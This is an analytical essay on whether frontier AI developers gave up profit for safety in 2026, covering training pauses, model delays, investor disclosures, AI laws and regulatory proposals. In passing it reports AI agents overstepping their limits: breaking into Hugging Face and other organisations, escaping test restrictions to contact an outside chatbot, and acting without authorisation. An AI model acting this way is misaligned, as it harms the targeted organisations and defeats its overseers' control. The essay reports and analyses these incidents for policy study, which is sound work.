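OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework allows the company to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first conclude that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. This last condition prevents two companies from repeatedly undercutting each other, but it also ties OpenAI's minimum to the behaviour of the least careful company at the frontier, which may have made no promises.

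In 2023 the White House also obtained joint voluntary commitments on testing, security and openness from a group of developers that eventually grew to sixteen. In 2025 researchers led by Jennifer Wang scored the companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting models from theft was 17 percent, with eleven companies scoring zero. The scores show how little an outsider could confirm, but they probably understate what the companies did, because a company can keep a promise without telling anyone and has good reasons not to describe its security in detail.

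At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they had set. A few more signed later. Williams and Freund count twelve companies with such frameworks by early 2026, so at least four of the signatories hadn't published one. Stopping development or release would cost a company more than publishing a framework, and Anthropic's new policy seems hard to reconcile with the promise to stop.

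### A forecast from 2024

*Corporate AI Labs' Odd Role in Their Own Governance* (2024), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicted much of this. It argues that staying at the frontier takes enormous computing power, which only large technology companies and investors can pay for, and that they won't fund a developer that might shelve an expensive model for reasons of conscience. Any developer that stays at the frontier therefore has to behave like a profit-maximiser, whatever its founders want. The essay's main example is OpenAI in 2023, when the board tried to remove Altman as chief executive and Microsoft nearly took away most of the company's staff and computing power within hours. The essay also predicts that companies will discard their safety policies once those policies become inconvenient.

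The essay's prediction about safety policies was mostly right. Nineteen months later, Anthropic dropped the most expensive part of its policy, citing competition. But it kept the rest, and it made the change before the promise had required it to pause. One reader of the essay had objected that companies would find it hard to abandon such policies without looking hypocritical. Karnofsky's year of effort suggests the reader was right about the difficulty, though Anthropic still dropped the promise.

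The claim that only profit-maximisers stay at the frontier is harder to test, because a company that cared only about money would have dropped the promise to pause, and so would one that sincerely accepted Karnofsky's reasons. The ASL-3 safeguards count slightly against the essay, because they cost money and annoyed customers, and Anthropic could have argued that Opus 4 didn't need them. But they may also have protected the company from a scandal. In hindsight, almost any sacrifice can look like an investment in reputation, so the claim means little unless its supporters say in advance what would refute it.

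The essay's practical forecast is mostly the same as that of Karnofsky, the architect of the new policy. He doesn't believe that such a policy will make any frontier company "unilaterally pause or slow AI development" by a significant amount. A company might still slow down for another reason, such as a frightening incident or pressure from its staff, without proving him wrong. Mowshowitz set himself a stricter test in April 2026, when he promised to admit publicly that he had misjudged Anthropic if it ever paused for an extended period even though doing so seriously hurt the company. By the end of November 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI had delayed work on their newest models.

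## Costly restraint by AI developers in 2026

No law required either company to delay, so these cases are the best recent evidence for the view that developers will give up profit for safety. The strength of that evidence depends on what each company gave up, what it kept selling during the delay, and whether it would have lost more by not delaying.

### OpenAI's pauses and its shelved model

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI called this an "unprecedented cyber incident", according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had stopped some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks. The pause covered models it was preparing for release.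 OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that it also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. It kept selling its existing models, and on 3 September it began releasing a new flagship, GPT-6 Astra. The pause probably slowed its progress somewhat but had little effect on its revenue.

OpenAI went further after an agent in a training run got past the company's internet restrictions on September 20th and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models (inference means running a trained model). The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier cases in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI gave no end date and said it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards.

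Later that month OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, and KTVU reports that OpenAI's own researchers raised the concerns. OpenAI still released a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol, so it gave up only the extra revenue from the stronger one. The loss may have been brief, since Mowshowitz was already looking ahead to GPT-6.2 Astra by late October.

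A company that cared only about money might also have shelved the model, because a business that lets an agent into its accounts needs it to stay within its instructions and might sue the developer if it didn't. The September pause is harder to explain this way, because it also stopped work on models that no customer was using yet. But it followed an embarrassing failure, and another one could have cost OpenAI far more than the pause did.

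### What Anthropic delayed

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) and *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) report that Anthropic announced a delayed release on 30 November. But Amodei said that Anthropic "delayed the pretraining of our next model by at least six weeks", as quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from a very large amount of text. Anthropic moved the start of this stage from November to January, and the release would come later. If the company shortens the later stages, it may release the model less than six weeks late, or even on time.

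Anthropic has also held back some finished models. Scripps News reports that it paused the general release of new advanced models while its safeguards caught up, and that Amodei wrote of "costly delays". The company still put other products on sale. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical Tech Trenches blog post, points out that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

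The training delay took no product off the market in 2026, so most of its cost will come in 2027. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue growth in the third quarter at 45 percent. If growth continued at that rate and the delay pushed all of it back by six weeks, revenue at any given time would be about 16 percent lower than without the delay, or around $2.6 billion a quarter at the third quarter's level. This estimate probably overstates lost sales, since existing models also bring in new customers, but it leaves out any lasting damage from losing a lead.

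Unused computing power could add to the cost. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, one set of Anthropic's contracts alone will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, which the company expected in December. Leaving that capacity idle for six weeks would waste over $4 billion. But Anthropic can use it to serve customers or run smaller experiments, and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that small-scale research continued. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on their later training anyway, which outsiders can't rule out.

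Moving staff may cost more than the delay. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Together they are perhaps 3 percent of about 5,300 employees, but a larger share of the teams that build the models. The first group moved indefinitely.

Amodei says that no incident, or credible concern about one, caused the November delay. But Anthropic had disclosed in July that Claude had hacked three organisations, which it found by reviewing 141,000 test runs. It had later stopped some training because of Claude's unauthorised actions, according to *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026). The delay may still have been voluntary in Amodei's sense, but these incidents had given the company ample reason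 to worry.

### The 14-day wait

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research to make future models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes the wait as an experiment. The wait gives people time to study the model first. Safety and security researchers can use the model during those 14 days, once Anthropic has decided it is safe to run internally.

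The wait probably slows Anthropic only slightly. If Anthropic trains such a model every three months, and each one makes capabilities research 20 percent faster than the one before, going without each new model for 14 days would lose less than three days of progress. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would lose several times as much.

Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself draws the line between capabilities research and safety research, and that Amodei doesn't say whether anyone will check the 14 days. The outside evaluators Anthropic has let in could check if the company showed them which jobs used the new model. The research nonprofit METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic in 2026 and estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's work was a real outside check, but Tech Trenches says Anthropic redacted most of the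 evidence METR found most informative.

### How much computing power goes to safety

A developer could show its priorities by publishing the share of its computing power that goes to safety research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says only that Anthropic has always given "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to the risks of AI. That fraction could be a tenth or a third, and "efforts" include staff time as well as computing power.

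In July 2023, OpenAI promised a new safety team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. It broke up the team less than a year later, and Fortune reported, citing unnamed people, that the team never received that much. Because the promise didn't cover computing power acquired later, the team's share would fall to 2 percent of the total if OpenAI's computing power grew tenfold.

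A published share would still be hard to interpret. Training a model to follow instructions makes it safer and easier to sell, so a company could truthfully report a high share without giving up any profit.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published its share prospectus on 26 October, five weeks before Amodei's essay. Tech Trenches found that the prospectus had already mentioned the delay among the risks to the business. The company said it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The prospectus is better evidence of a delay than the essay, because a company can be sued for misleading investors in a prospectus. Outsiders still can't check when pretraining was originally due to start.

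Anthropic warns investors about the cost of accidents as well as the cost of its safety measures. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes its warning that it might have to withdraw or retrain models "at significant expense". Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports its warning that a serious incident at any developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and lead to sweeping regulation. An investor could reasonably conclude that some caution is good for business.

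The founders describe Anthropic to investors as "a deeply values-driven organization". They also present its mission as a competitive advantage that attracts talented staff, according to Newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*. Mowshowitz thinks the company played down the danger and its willingness to pay for safety to sound like a normal business. If so, the prospectus may understate how much the founders would sacrifice for safety, while Amodei's essays, written for the public and for lawmakers, may overstate it.

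Ordinary shareholders can't vote Anthropic's founders out over a delay, because a single special share gives the founders as a group 50.1 percent of the votes on normal matters, however many new shares the company issues. Roberto Tallarita expects investors to press a listed company when safety hurts its profits, but Anthropic's investors can only complain or sell. Anthropic also had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so a low share price wouldn't threaten it soon. But Mowshowitz estimates that the company has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power, and it can't pay for that without rapid growth.

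This lets the founders give up profit if they want to. They have said they won't slow frontier development unless the rest of the industry does too, though they did delay one training run on their own. Mowshowitz also interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI. The founders therefore seem willing to accept a delay of some weeks on their own, but not to stop competing.

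### Why one day's share price proves little

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on 30 November and closed at $106.45, according to the Associated Press report carried by WPXI. The company was worth around $1.3 trillion at the time, so the rise added very roughly $180 billion to its value, more than 20 times its revenue for six weeks. Starting a training run later seems unlikely to be worth that much, so the rise is weak evidence that investors reward restraint.

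MSCI, which compiles widely used share indexes, was also adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close that day, so funds that track them had to buy the shares. Over the weekend people in the industry had exchanged rumours that Anthropic had found a way to defeat some encryption. The next day, Semblen's *Anthropic delays training of next AI model* reports, the company announced a result of this kind, which it said had no practical consequences for today's security systems. Amodei also wrote in the essay that Claude was helping Anthropic replace outside software with its own, and shares in software companies such as Salesforce and Adobe fell.

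Economists try to isolate the effect of news with an event study, which compares a share's actual return with the return it would normally have had on such a day:

abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

Here a is the share's usual daily drift and b is how strongly it tends to move with the market. Suppose AI shares rose 4 percent that day, and Anthropic's have no drift and normally move 1.5 times as much. The expected return would be 6 percent and the abnormal return 9.9 percent. Researchers usually estimate a and b from several months of trading, but Anthropic's shares had traded on only six earlier days. In that time the company had lost about a third of its peak value of $2 trillion, so large moves weren't unusual.

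A study would also need to establish when investors first learned of the delay. They could have read about it on 26 October, before the shares were trading. People were already betting on Anthropic's value in prediction markets, so a researcher could look for a jump there, but the prospectus contained more than 300 pages of other news that could also have moved prices. A convincing answer would require many delays by several listed companies, on days when nothing else important happened to them.

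Tech Trenches mentions the index funds but still concludes that the market "did not read six weeks as a cost". Even that conclusion is too strong, because forced buying by those funds could have hidden a fall in the share price. If a good study found that delays raise share prices, that would be evidence against calling them sacrifices.

### Four reasons a developer might hold back

The best evidence of conscience among AI developers is from 2022. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude that spring and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, as it explained in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023). It had no other chatbot on sale, and no accident had prompted the decision. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and quickly became the best-known AI company in the world. Anthropic released Claude the following March, so it gave up most of a year of sales and the chance to be first.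 But nobody knew how popular chatbots would be, so Anthropic may not have realised how much it was giving up.

Conscience explains the 2026 delays less clearly. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent, and a six-week delay is a small response to a danger of that size. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, and probably an international agreement. Roger Dearnaley, another commenter under StanislavKrym's post, defends Anthropic's position with a rough calculation: if AI has an 80 percent chance of going well when Anthropic moves quickly, and a 60 percent chance when someone else does, then a conscientious company shouldn't stop alone. His argument holds only if Anthropic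 is right about being safer, and a company that wanted only to win would also refuse to stop.

Fear of lawsuits and investigations would explain OpenAI's behaviour well, since its pauses followed break-ins and other unauthorised actions by its agents. Anthropic has similar fears. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company tells investors people could sue it over harm its models cause, and that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. Fear of legal action explains the November delay less well if Amodei is right that no incident prompted it. He also wants lawmakers to leave companies liable for harm caused by their carelessness, which someone mainly afraid of being sued would be unlikely to request.

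Reputation matters most with staff. When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei tells them to say so to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. By late November Anthropic's reputation needed repair. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company, a coalition had declared that it wasn't a safe lab, and more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its offices on the day its shares began trading. The protest and the coalition's statement could explain why Amodei publicised the delay, but not why the company chose it, because it had made that decision by 26 October, before either event.

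A company that restrains itself to protect its reputation may do less when nobody is watching. Google's Gemini model hacked into three companies during a test in May 2026, and Google disclosed this only in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. Customers may also push a developer to be careful if they worry about security, or to hurry if they want the newest model at once. Anthropic would have good reason to respond to either kind of pressure, since Newmoney reports that five customers provided a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

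Commercial advantage explains much of the November delay, because Anthropic used the time partly to protect its own property. A thief who copied the weights could use the model without paying, and one who stole the company's research methods could build a rival. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues and set up restricted computing systems for its most sensitive models. These measures protect the public from criminals who might steal a dangerous model, but a self-interested company would want them too. In the lines Tech Trenches quotes, the prospectus mentions only theft as the reason for the delay. The essay also gives alignment as a reason, meaning work to make the model behave as its developer intends.

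The timing also made the delay less of a sacrifice. Mowshowitz thought that Opus 5.5 had put Anthropic clearly ahead for the moment, and Dearnaley observes that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about as much as the delay slowed Anthropic. Anthropic probably gave up more when it held back Mythos from February to June. Amodei wrote that it gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", though it was in the lead then as well. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing despite a real sacrifice, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no choice.

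These motives can work together, and a manager may not know which one decided the matter. They do predict different behaviour in some situations.

| Would the company do this? | If conscience is the main motive | If it mainly fears lawsuits | If it mainly wants a good reputation | If it mainly wants an advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay a dangerous model that outsiders don't know about | Yes | Perhaps, since a court could obtain its records | Only to keep its staff happy | Only to protect its secrets |
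| Keep waiting while a careless rival overtakes it | Often, unless it thinks that staying ahead is safer | Yes, if the expected damages exceed the loss | Perhaps, if customers and staff care enough | No |
| Stay just as careful after a law protects it from lawsuits | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, if care still pays |
| Pay for safety work that helps only outsiders | Yes | Only if those outsiders could sue | Yes, if it can publicise the work | No |

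Board minutes and internal messages from before 26 October would show which reasons Anthropic's managers discussed when nobody expected the delay to be reported. The outside evaluators could look for these documents, and could check the computing records to see whether a large training run had really been due to start in November. A more informative test may come in January. Amodei has said that Anthropic will wait longer if its security and alignment work isn't good enough by then. If Anthropic still waits after a rival has just released a better model, it will be much harder to argue that it delays only when it loses little by waiting.

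## Laws and proposals: the price of obeying and of disobeying

If Anthropic starts training its next model in January before its safety work is ready, it will break a promise but probably not a law. The existing laws on frontier AI mostly require developers to publish their safety policies, test their models and report serious incidents. How well these laws work on a company that cares only about profit depends on how much compliance costs, how large the fines are, how often breaches are discovered, and whether anyone can stop a release.

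### What the laws require

The European Union's AI Act requires the most of developers. Those who make the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, test them for weaknesses by attacking them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations belongs in this group. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that don't comply.

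California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and the largest training runs to publish a safety framework, follow it, and issue a report with each new frontier model. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei groups the three together as transparency legislation that Anthropic supported. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 the dangers were too unclear for lawmakers to target them well, so it made sense to start by making companies disclose what they were doing.

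| Law | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum fine | Can the authorities stop a release under this law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Without undue delay | 3 percent of the preceding year's worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more | The Commission can request a restriction or recall, and fine a refusal |
| California SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | $1 million per violation | No |
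| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No |

The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 was much stronger than the final law. It banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the fines down to a tenth of those amounts, and the final law does not include the ban.

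The duties that remain are cheap for a company of Anthropic's size. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier 2026) cites an estimate that the average firm spends 1.34 percent of its labour costs on regulatory tasks. If AI laws added that much again, Anthropic would need about 70 more people on top of its 5,300. At $500,000 each, a figure chosen only for illustration, they would cost $35 million a year, which the company earned in about five hours in the third quarter of 2026. Such costs can grow, though. The paper also cites an estimate that extra quality checks account for 41 percent of the cost of steel for nuclear plants.

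Waiting six weeks costs a developer far more than paperwork does, and none of these laws orders it to wait. The EU's law comes closest, because a developer that released a model without explaining its odd test runs might be failing to reduce a serious risk. In California, a developer that promised in its framework to investigate such runs would break the law if it didn't. But the developer writes the framework, so this rule gives it a reason to promise little.

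### How breaches come to light

OpenAI told California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). That is about a third, the same share of violations that Gujarat's auditors reported when the plants paid them. The comparison is rough, because the law doesn't require companies to disclose every incident publicly, and some of the 80 may have been trivial. But Bonta learned the larger number only after he opened an investigation.

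Sometimes a company doesn't know that an incident has happened. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* notes that OpenAI claims to have learned of the Hugging Face attack from Hugging Face, days later. A duty to report incidents can reward poor monitoring, since a company that doesn't watch its agents closely will have fewer incidents to report. Companies have the same incentive to search only lightly for dangerous abilities.

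The EU has had similar trouble getting incidents reported. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software, and hasn't said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* suggests this may be partly because the scope of the duty is unclear. The Act defines a serious incident mainly by its results, such as deaths or damage to critical infrastructure, so a company can argue that a break-in that did little harm doesn't count. The Commission can demand documents and test a model itself, but only once it suspects a problem.

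Bonta sued OpenAI in November under older laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. He is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. The total would be $400,000 if the court counted each of 80 incidents once, but it could be far larger if the court counted misleading statements instead. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, at $1,250 for each piece of misleading marketing.

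The suit's other remedies may worry OpenAI more. Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change how it tests models and to give up any profit it made from the alleged misconduct. That profit has no fixed cap, and giving up all of it would remove the reason for cutting corners. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI company has found, and that it has strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the claims, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

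### The EU's fine against six weeks of revenue

The EU's maximum fine is the largest of the three, and it rises with a company's revenue. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was about $4.6 billion, so a fine of 3 percent would be $138 million. At its third-quarter rate in 2026, the company took in roughly $7.8 billion every six weeks, so the fine would equal about 18 hours of revenue.

This comparison is unfair to the law in two ways. In EU competition cases, the preceding year normally means the year before the authority decides on the fine. If the AI Act works the same way, a fine imposed in 2027 would depend on turnover in 2026. Anthropic's turnover was $33.1 billion in the first nine months of 2026. If fourth-quarter turnover matches the third quarter's, the year's total will be about $50 billion and the maximum fine about $1.5 billion. If turnover grows another 45 percent in the fourth quarter,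 the maximum will be about $1.7 billion.

A delay also loses only part of the revenue for those weeks, so what matters is how large a share it loses.

| Turnover used for the fine | Maximum fine | Share of six weeks' revenue that the fine outweighs if it is certain | The same if the chance of paying is 25 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, about $4.6 billion | $138 million | 1.8 percent | 0.4 percent |
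| 2026, about $50 billion | $1.5 billion | 19 percent | 5 percent |

The six-week delay in the running example costs the developer $1 billion, or about 13 percent of Anthropic's revenue for that period. If the developer were certain to be fined for not waiting, a fine based on 2026 turnover would be large enough to make waiting more profitable. With a 25 percent chance of that fine, the expected penalty is $375 million, and a company that waits anyway sacrifices $625 million. A fine based on 2025 turnover would fall far short of the cost of the delay, even if it were certain.

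A penalty cap based on last year's revenue suits companies that grow slowly. Anthropic earned more than three times as much in one quarter of 2026 as in all of 2025, so at that pace the cap is badly out of date by the time a company breaks the law. Lawmakers could fix this fairly easily by basing the cap on revenue in the latest quarter, or on what the company gained from the breach.

### Keeping a model off the market

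The Commission can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Suppose that a fifth of Anthropic's sales are in the EU and that the Commission keeps its newest models off the market there for six months. At the third-quarter rate, the company's EU sales over that period would be about $6.7 billion. If 80 percent of this comes from models less than six months old, up to $5.4 billion is at risk. Even a 25 percent chance of such an order has an expected cost of up to $1.3 billion, more than the $1 billion the company would lose by waiting. Some customers would go back to older models, so the true figure is lower, but it is still far larger than any fine under these laws.

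Power over a release also works on a company that can't pay a fine, and a similar power finally made Volkswagen confess. But the EU's version is weaker than it sounds. Under the Act, the order is called a request, and the penalty for refusing it is a fine under the same 3 percent cap. A developer could in theory decide that its European sales were worth more than the fine and keep selling. But it would certainly be caught, because the model would be on public sale, and few hospitals or banks would want to depend on a product the Commission had told them was unsafe. The bigger weakness is probably that regulators rarely use such drastic penalties. Refusing a new model is easier than recalling an old one, because nobody depends on the new one yet.

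### What Congress has done since October

Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by 2 December 2026, when *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported on a debate in Washington about whether it should. But the bills have become much stronger. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three that would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, have it evaluate advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. Under Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a developer would need approval before every release of an advanced model. The other two are the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft, and the FRONTIER Act, which is the least prescriptive of the three.

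A fourth bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a system after a serious incident. A developer that defied an emergency order would be fined up to $20 million a day. Anthropic took in about $183 million a day in the third quarter. Six weeks of defiance would cost at most $840 million, less than the $1 billion that a delay costs in the running example.

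The bill also wouldn't have covered the incident that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that the bill counts an incident only if it happens outside structured testing and involves a system offered to others. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on an unreleased model and escaped from a test.

Democrats won both houses in November, and the new Congress meets in January. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects members of both parties to press for rules on frontier models but warns that divided government makes the timing of any law uncertain. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) think the states may move faster.

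### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord that describes four layers of control. The company monitors its models during training and use for dangers such as hacking and help with chemical or biological weapons. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses whether it does. An independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the problems are fixed.

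Trump called the accord "morally binding". National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord creates no legal duty, penalty, supervising agency or certification system, and doesn't specify what an auditor must test. According to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, every signatory already had all four layers in some form. If so, complying takes almost no extra effort or money and the signatories don't need a penalty to make them do it, but the accord also won't change much.

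The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer-protection regulator, could still punish a company for breaking its promise. Federal law bans deceptive business practices, which include making a promise that affects what customers buy and then not keeping it. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes the accord's statement that companies should develop AI "in a way that builds trust with customers and the public". That wording would make it hard for a signatory to argue that customers weren't meant to rely on the accord.

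The FTC can rarely fine a company for a first deception of this kind, so it usually starts by obtaining an order requiring the company to keep its word, often for 20 years. Each violation of that order can cost the company more than $50,000. Facebook accepted an order about its privacy promises in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking it. So a developer that ignores the accord today risks an investigation and an order, and would face large fines only if it then broke the order.

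The FTC could easily show that a company had broken a promise to hire an auditor or set up a board committee, but proving that its controls weren't "robust" would take expert witnesses and perhaps years. This kind of enforcement also punishes companies for what they promise, so their lawyers will advise them to promise less. Anthropic's 2023 pledge to pause would have given the FTC a stronger basis for enforcement than anything in the accord.

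The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, likes the accord's flexibility, including that each developer can choose its own auditor without needing a government licence. The Gujarat trial suggests that letting developers choose their auditors is the accord's worst feature. Cato's better point is that nobody has said which sanctions the government may use, whether a good audit protects a company, or what happens to a developer that never signed. Officials could therefore punish companies they dislike, and Cato says they have already used export controls as a de facto ban on some of Anthropic's models.

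The administration has more influence over releases than the accord suggests. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect formalise what the administration already does. They also report that the White House's SI Force (short for Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI) has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. But in September the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) was still asking Trump to publish the voluntary framework under which the government reviews new models. An unwritten power to delay releases may well frighten developers into obeying, but they can't know in advance what they will be required to do, and a company with allies in the White House may not have to obey at all.

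### What the proposals ask of developers

Supporters of stronger rules have suggested very different ways to make developers comply.

| Proposal | What it asks of a developer | Why a selfish developer would do it |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory outside tests | To pass them before selling a model | It can't sell a model that fails |
| A 60-to-90-day waiting period | Not to use a new model for research straight away | Rivals have to wait too, and cheating brings a penalty |
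| Shared limits on capability | To stop at the limit until monitoring improves | Its rivals stop as well |
| Tax credits and government contracts | To do more safety work | It gets paid |
| Liability and compulsory insurance | To pay for harm and carry insurance | Carelessness raises its premiums |
| Licensed private verifiers | To buy an evaluation from one of them | It can't sell a model without one |
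| Rules that start later | To comply once AI makes that cheap | Complying costs little |

**Tests and the power to block.** In June, Amodei proposed a system based on the Federal Aviation Administration, which tests new aircraft and can ground them. Qualified outsiders would test every AI model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release, but only because of these dangers and with protection against political favouritism. This power would make compliance profitable far more reliably than the fines in existing law. It would still depend on tests that can find the danger, so the strange test runs would remain a problem. An inspector who can't interpret them would have to either block a model that is probably safe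 or approve one that may be dangerous.

**The waiting period.** In November Amodei added that a developer should wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help build its successors. Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* quotes him comparing the wait to a "control rod", which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. The rule would also weaken the incentive to race. Today, a developer that gets three months ahead gains three months of faster research. If it had to wait for most of that time, its rivals could nearly catch up before it benefited. But customers can't see how a developer uses a model internally, so inspectors would need records of what each computer was doing. A foreign developer not bound by the rule would also gain whatever advantage the others gave up.

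The law would also have to define "significantly more capable", and every developer would benefit from concluding that its own new model was only slightly better.

**A shared ceiling.** Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed a number that could serve this purpose. A language model reads text piece by piece and gives each possible next piece a probability. Call the probability it gave to the piece that really came next p, and average over N pieces:

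log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) ÷ N

The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on a set of OpenAI's own code, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model about 0.76, where a lower score means better predictions. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5's uncertainty was equivalent to choosing between about 2.7 equally likely options, and the recent model's to choosing between about 2.1. Pachocki expects new and transformative abilities somewhere between 0.68 and 0.70. He wants developers to agree on limits, based on this score and other measurements, and not to cross them until they can monitor their models better. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) stresses that 0.68 to 0.70 is an extrapolation, not the limit he proposes.

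The score's great advantage over a search for dangerous abilities is that a developer can't lower its own costs by measuring badly, because it needs the score to train the model at all. But Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although they came out almost three years apart, because nearly all the progress in between came from training after the first stage. A ceiling on this score alone would push developers towards that later training. Developers also use different data and split text differently, which makes their scores hard to compare. Microsoft avoided this problem by testing a model on OpenAI's own data, where the model scored 0.819, but Microsoft needed OpenAI's permission.

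Pachocki's plan is a conditional commitment, and it has the usual weakness that a company can leave when the race is close. His company did give something up by publishing the scores, since competitors can see from them how far along it is.

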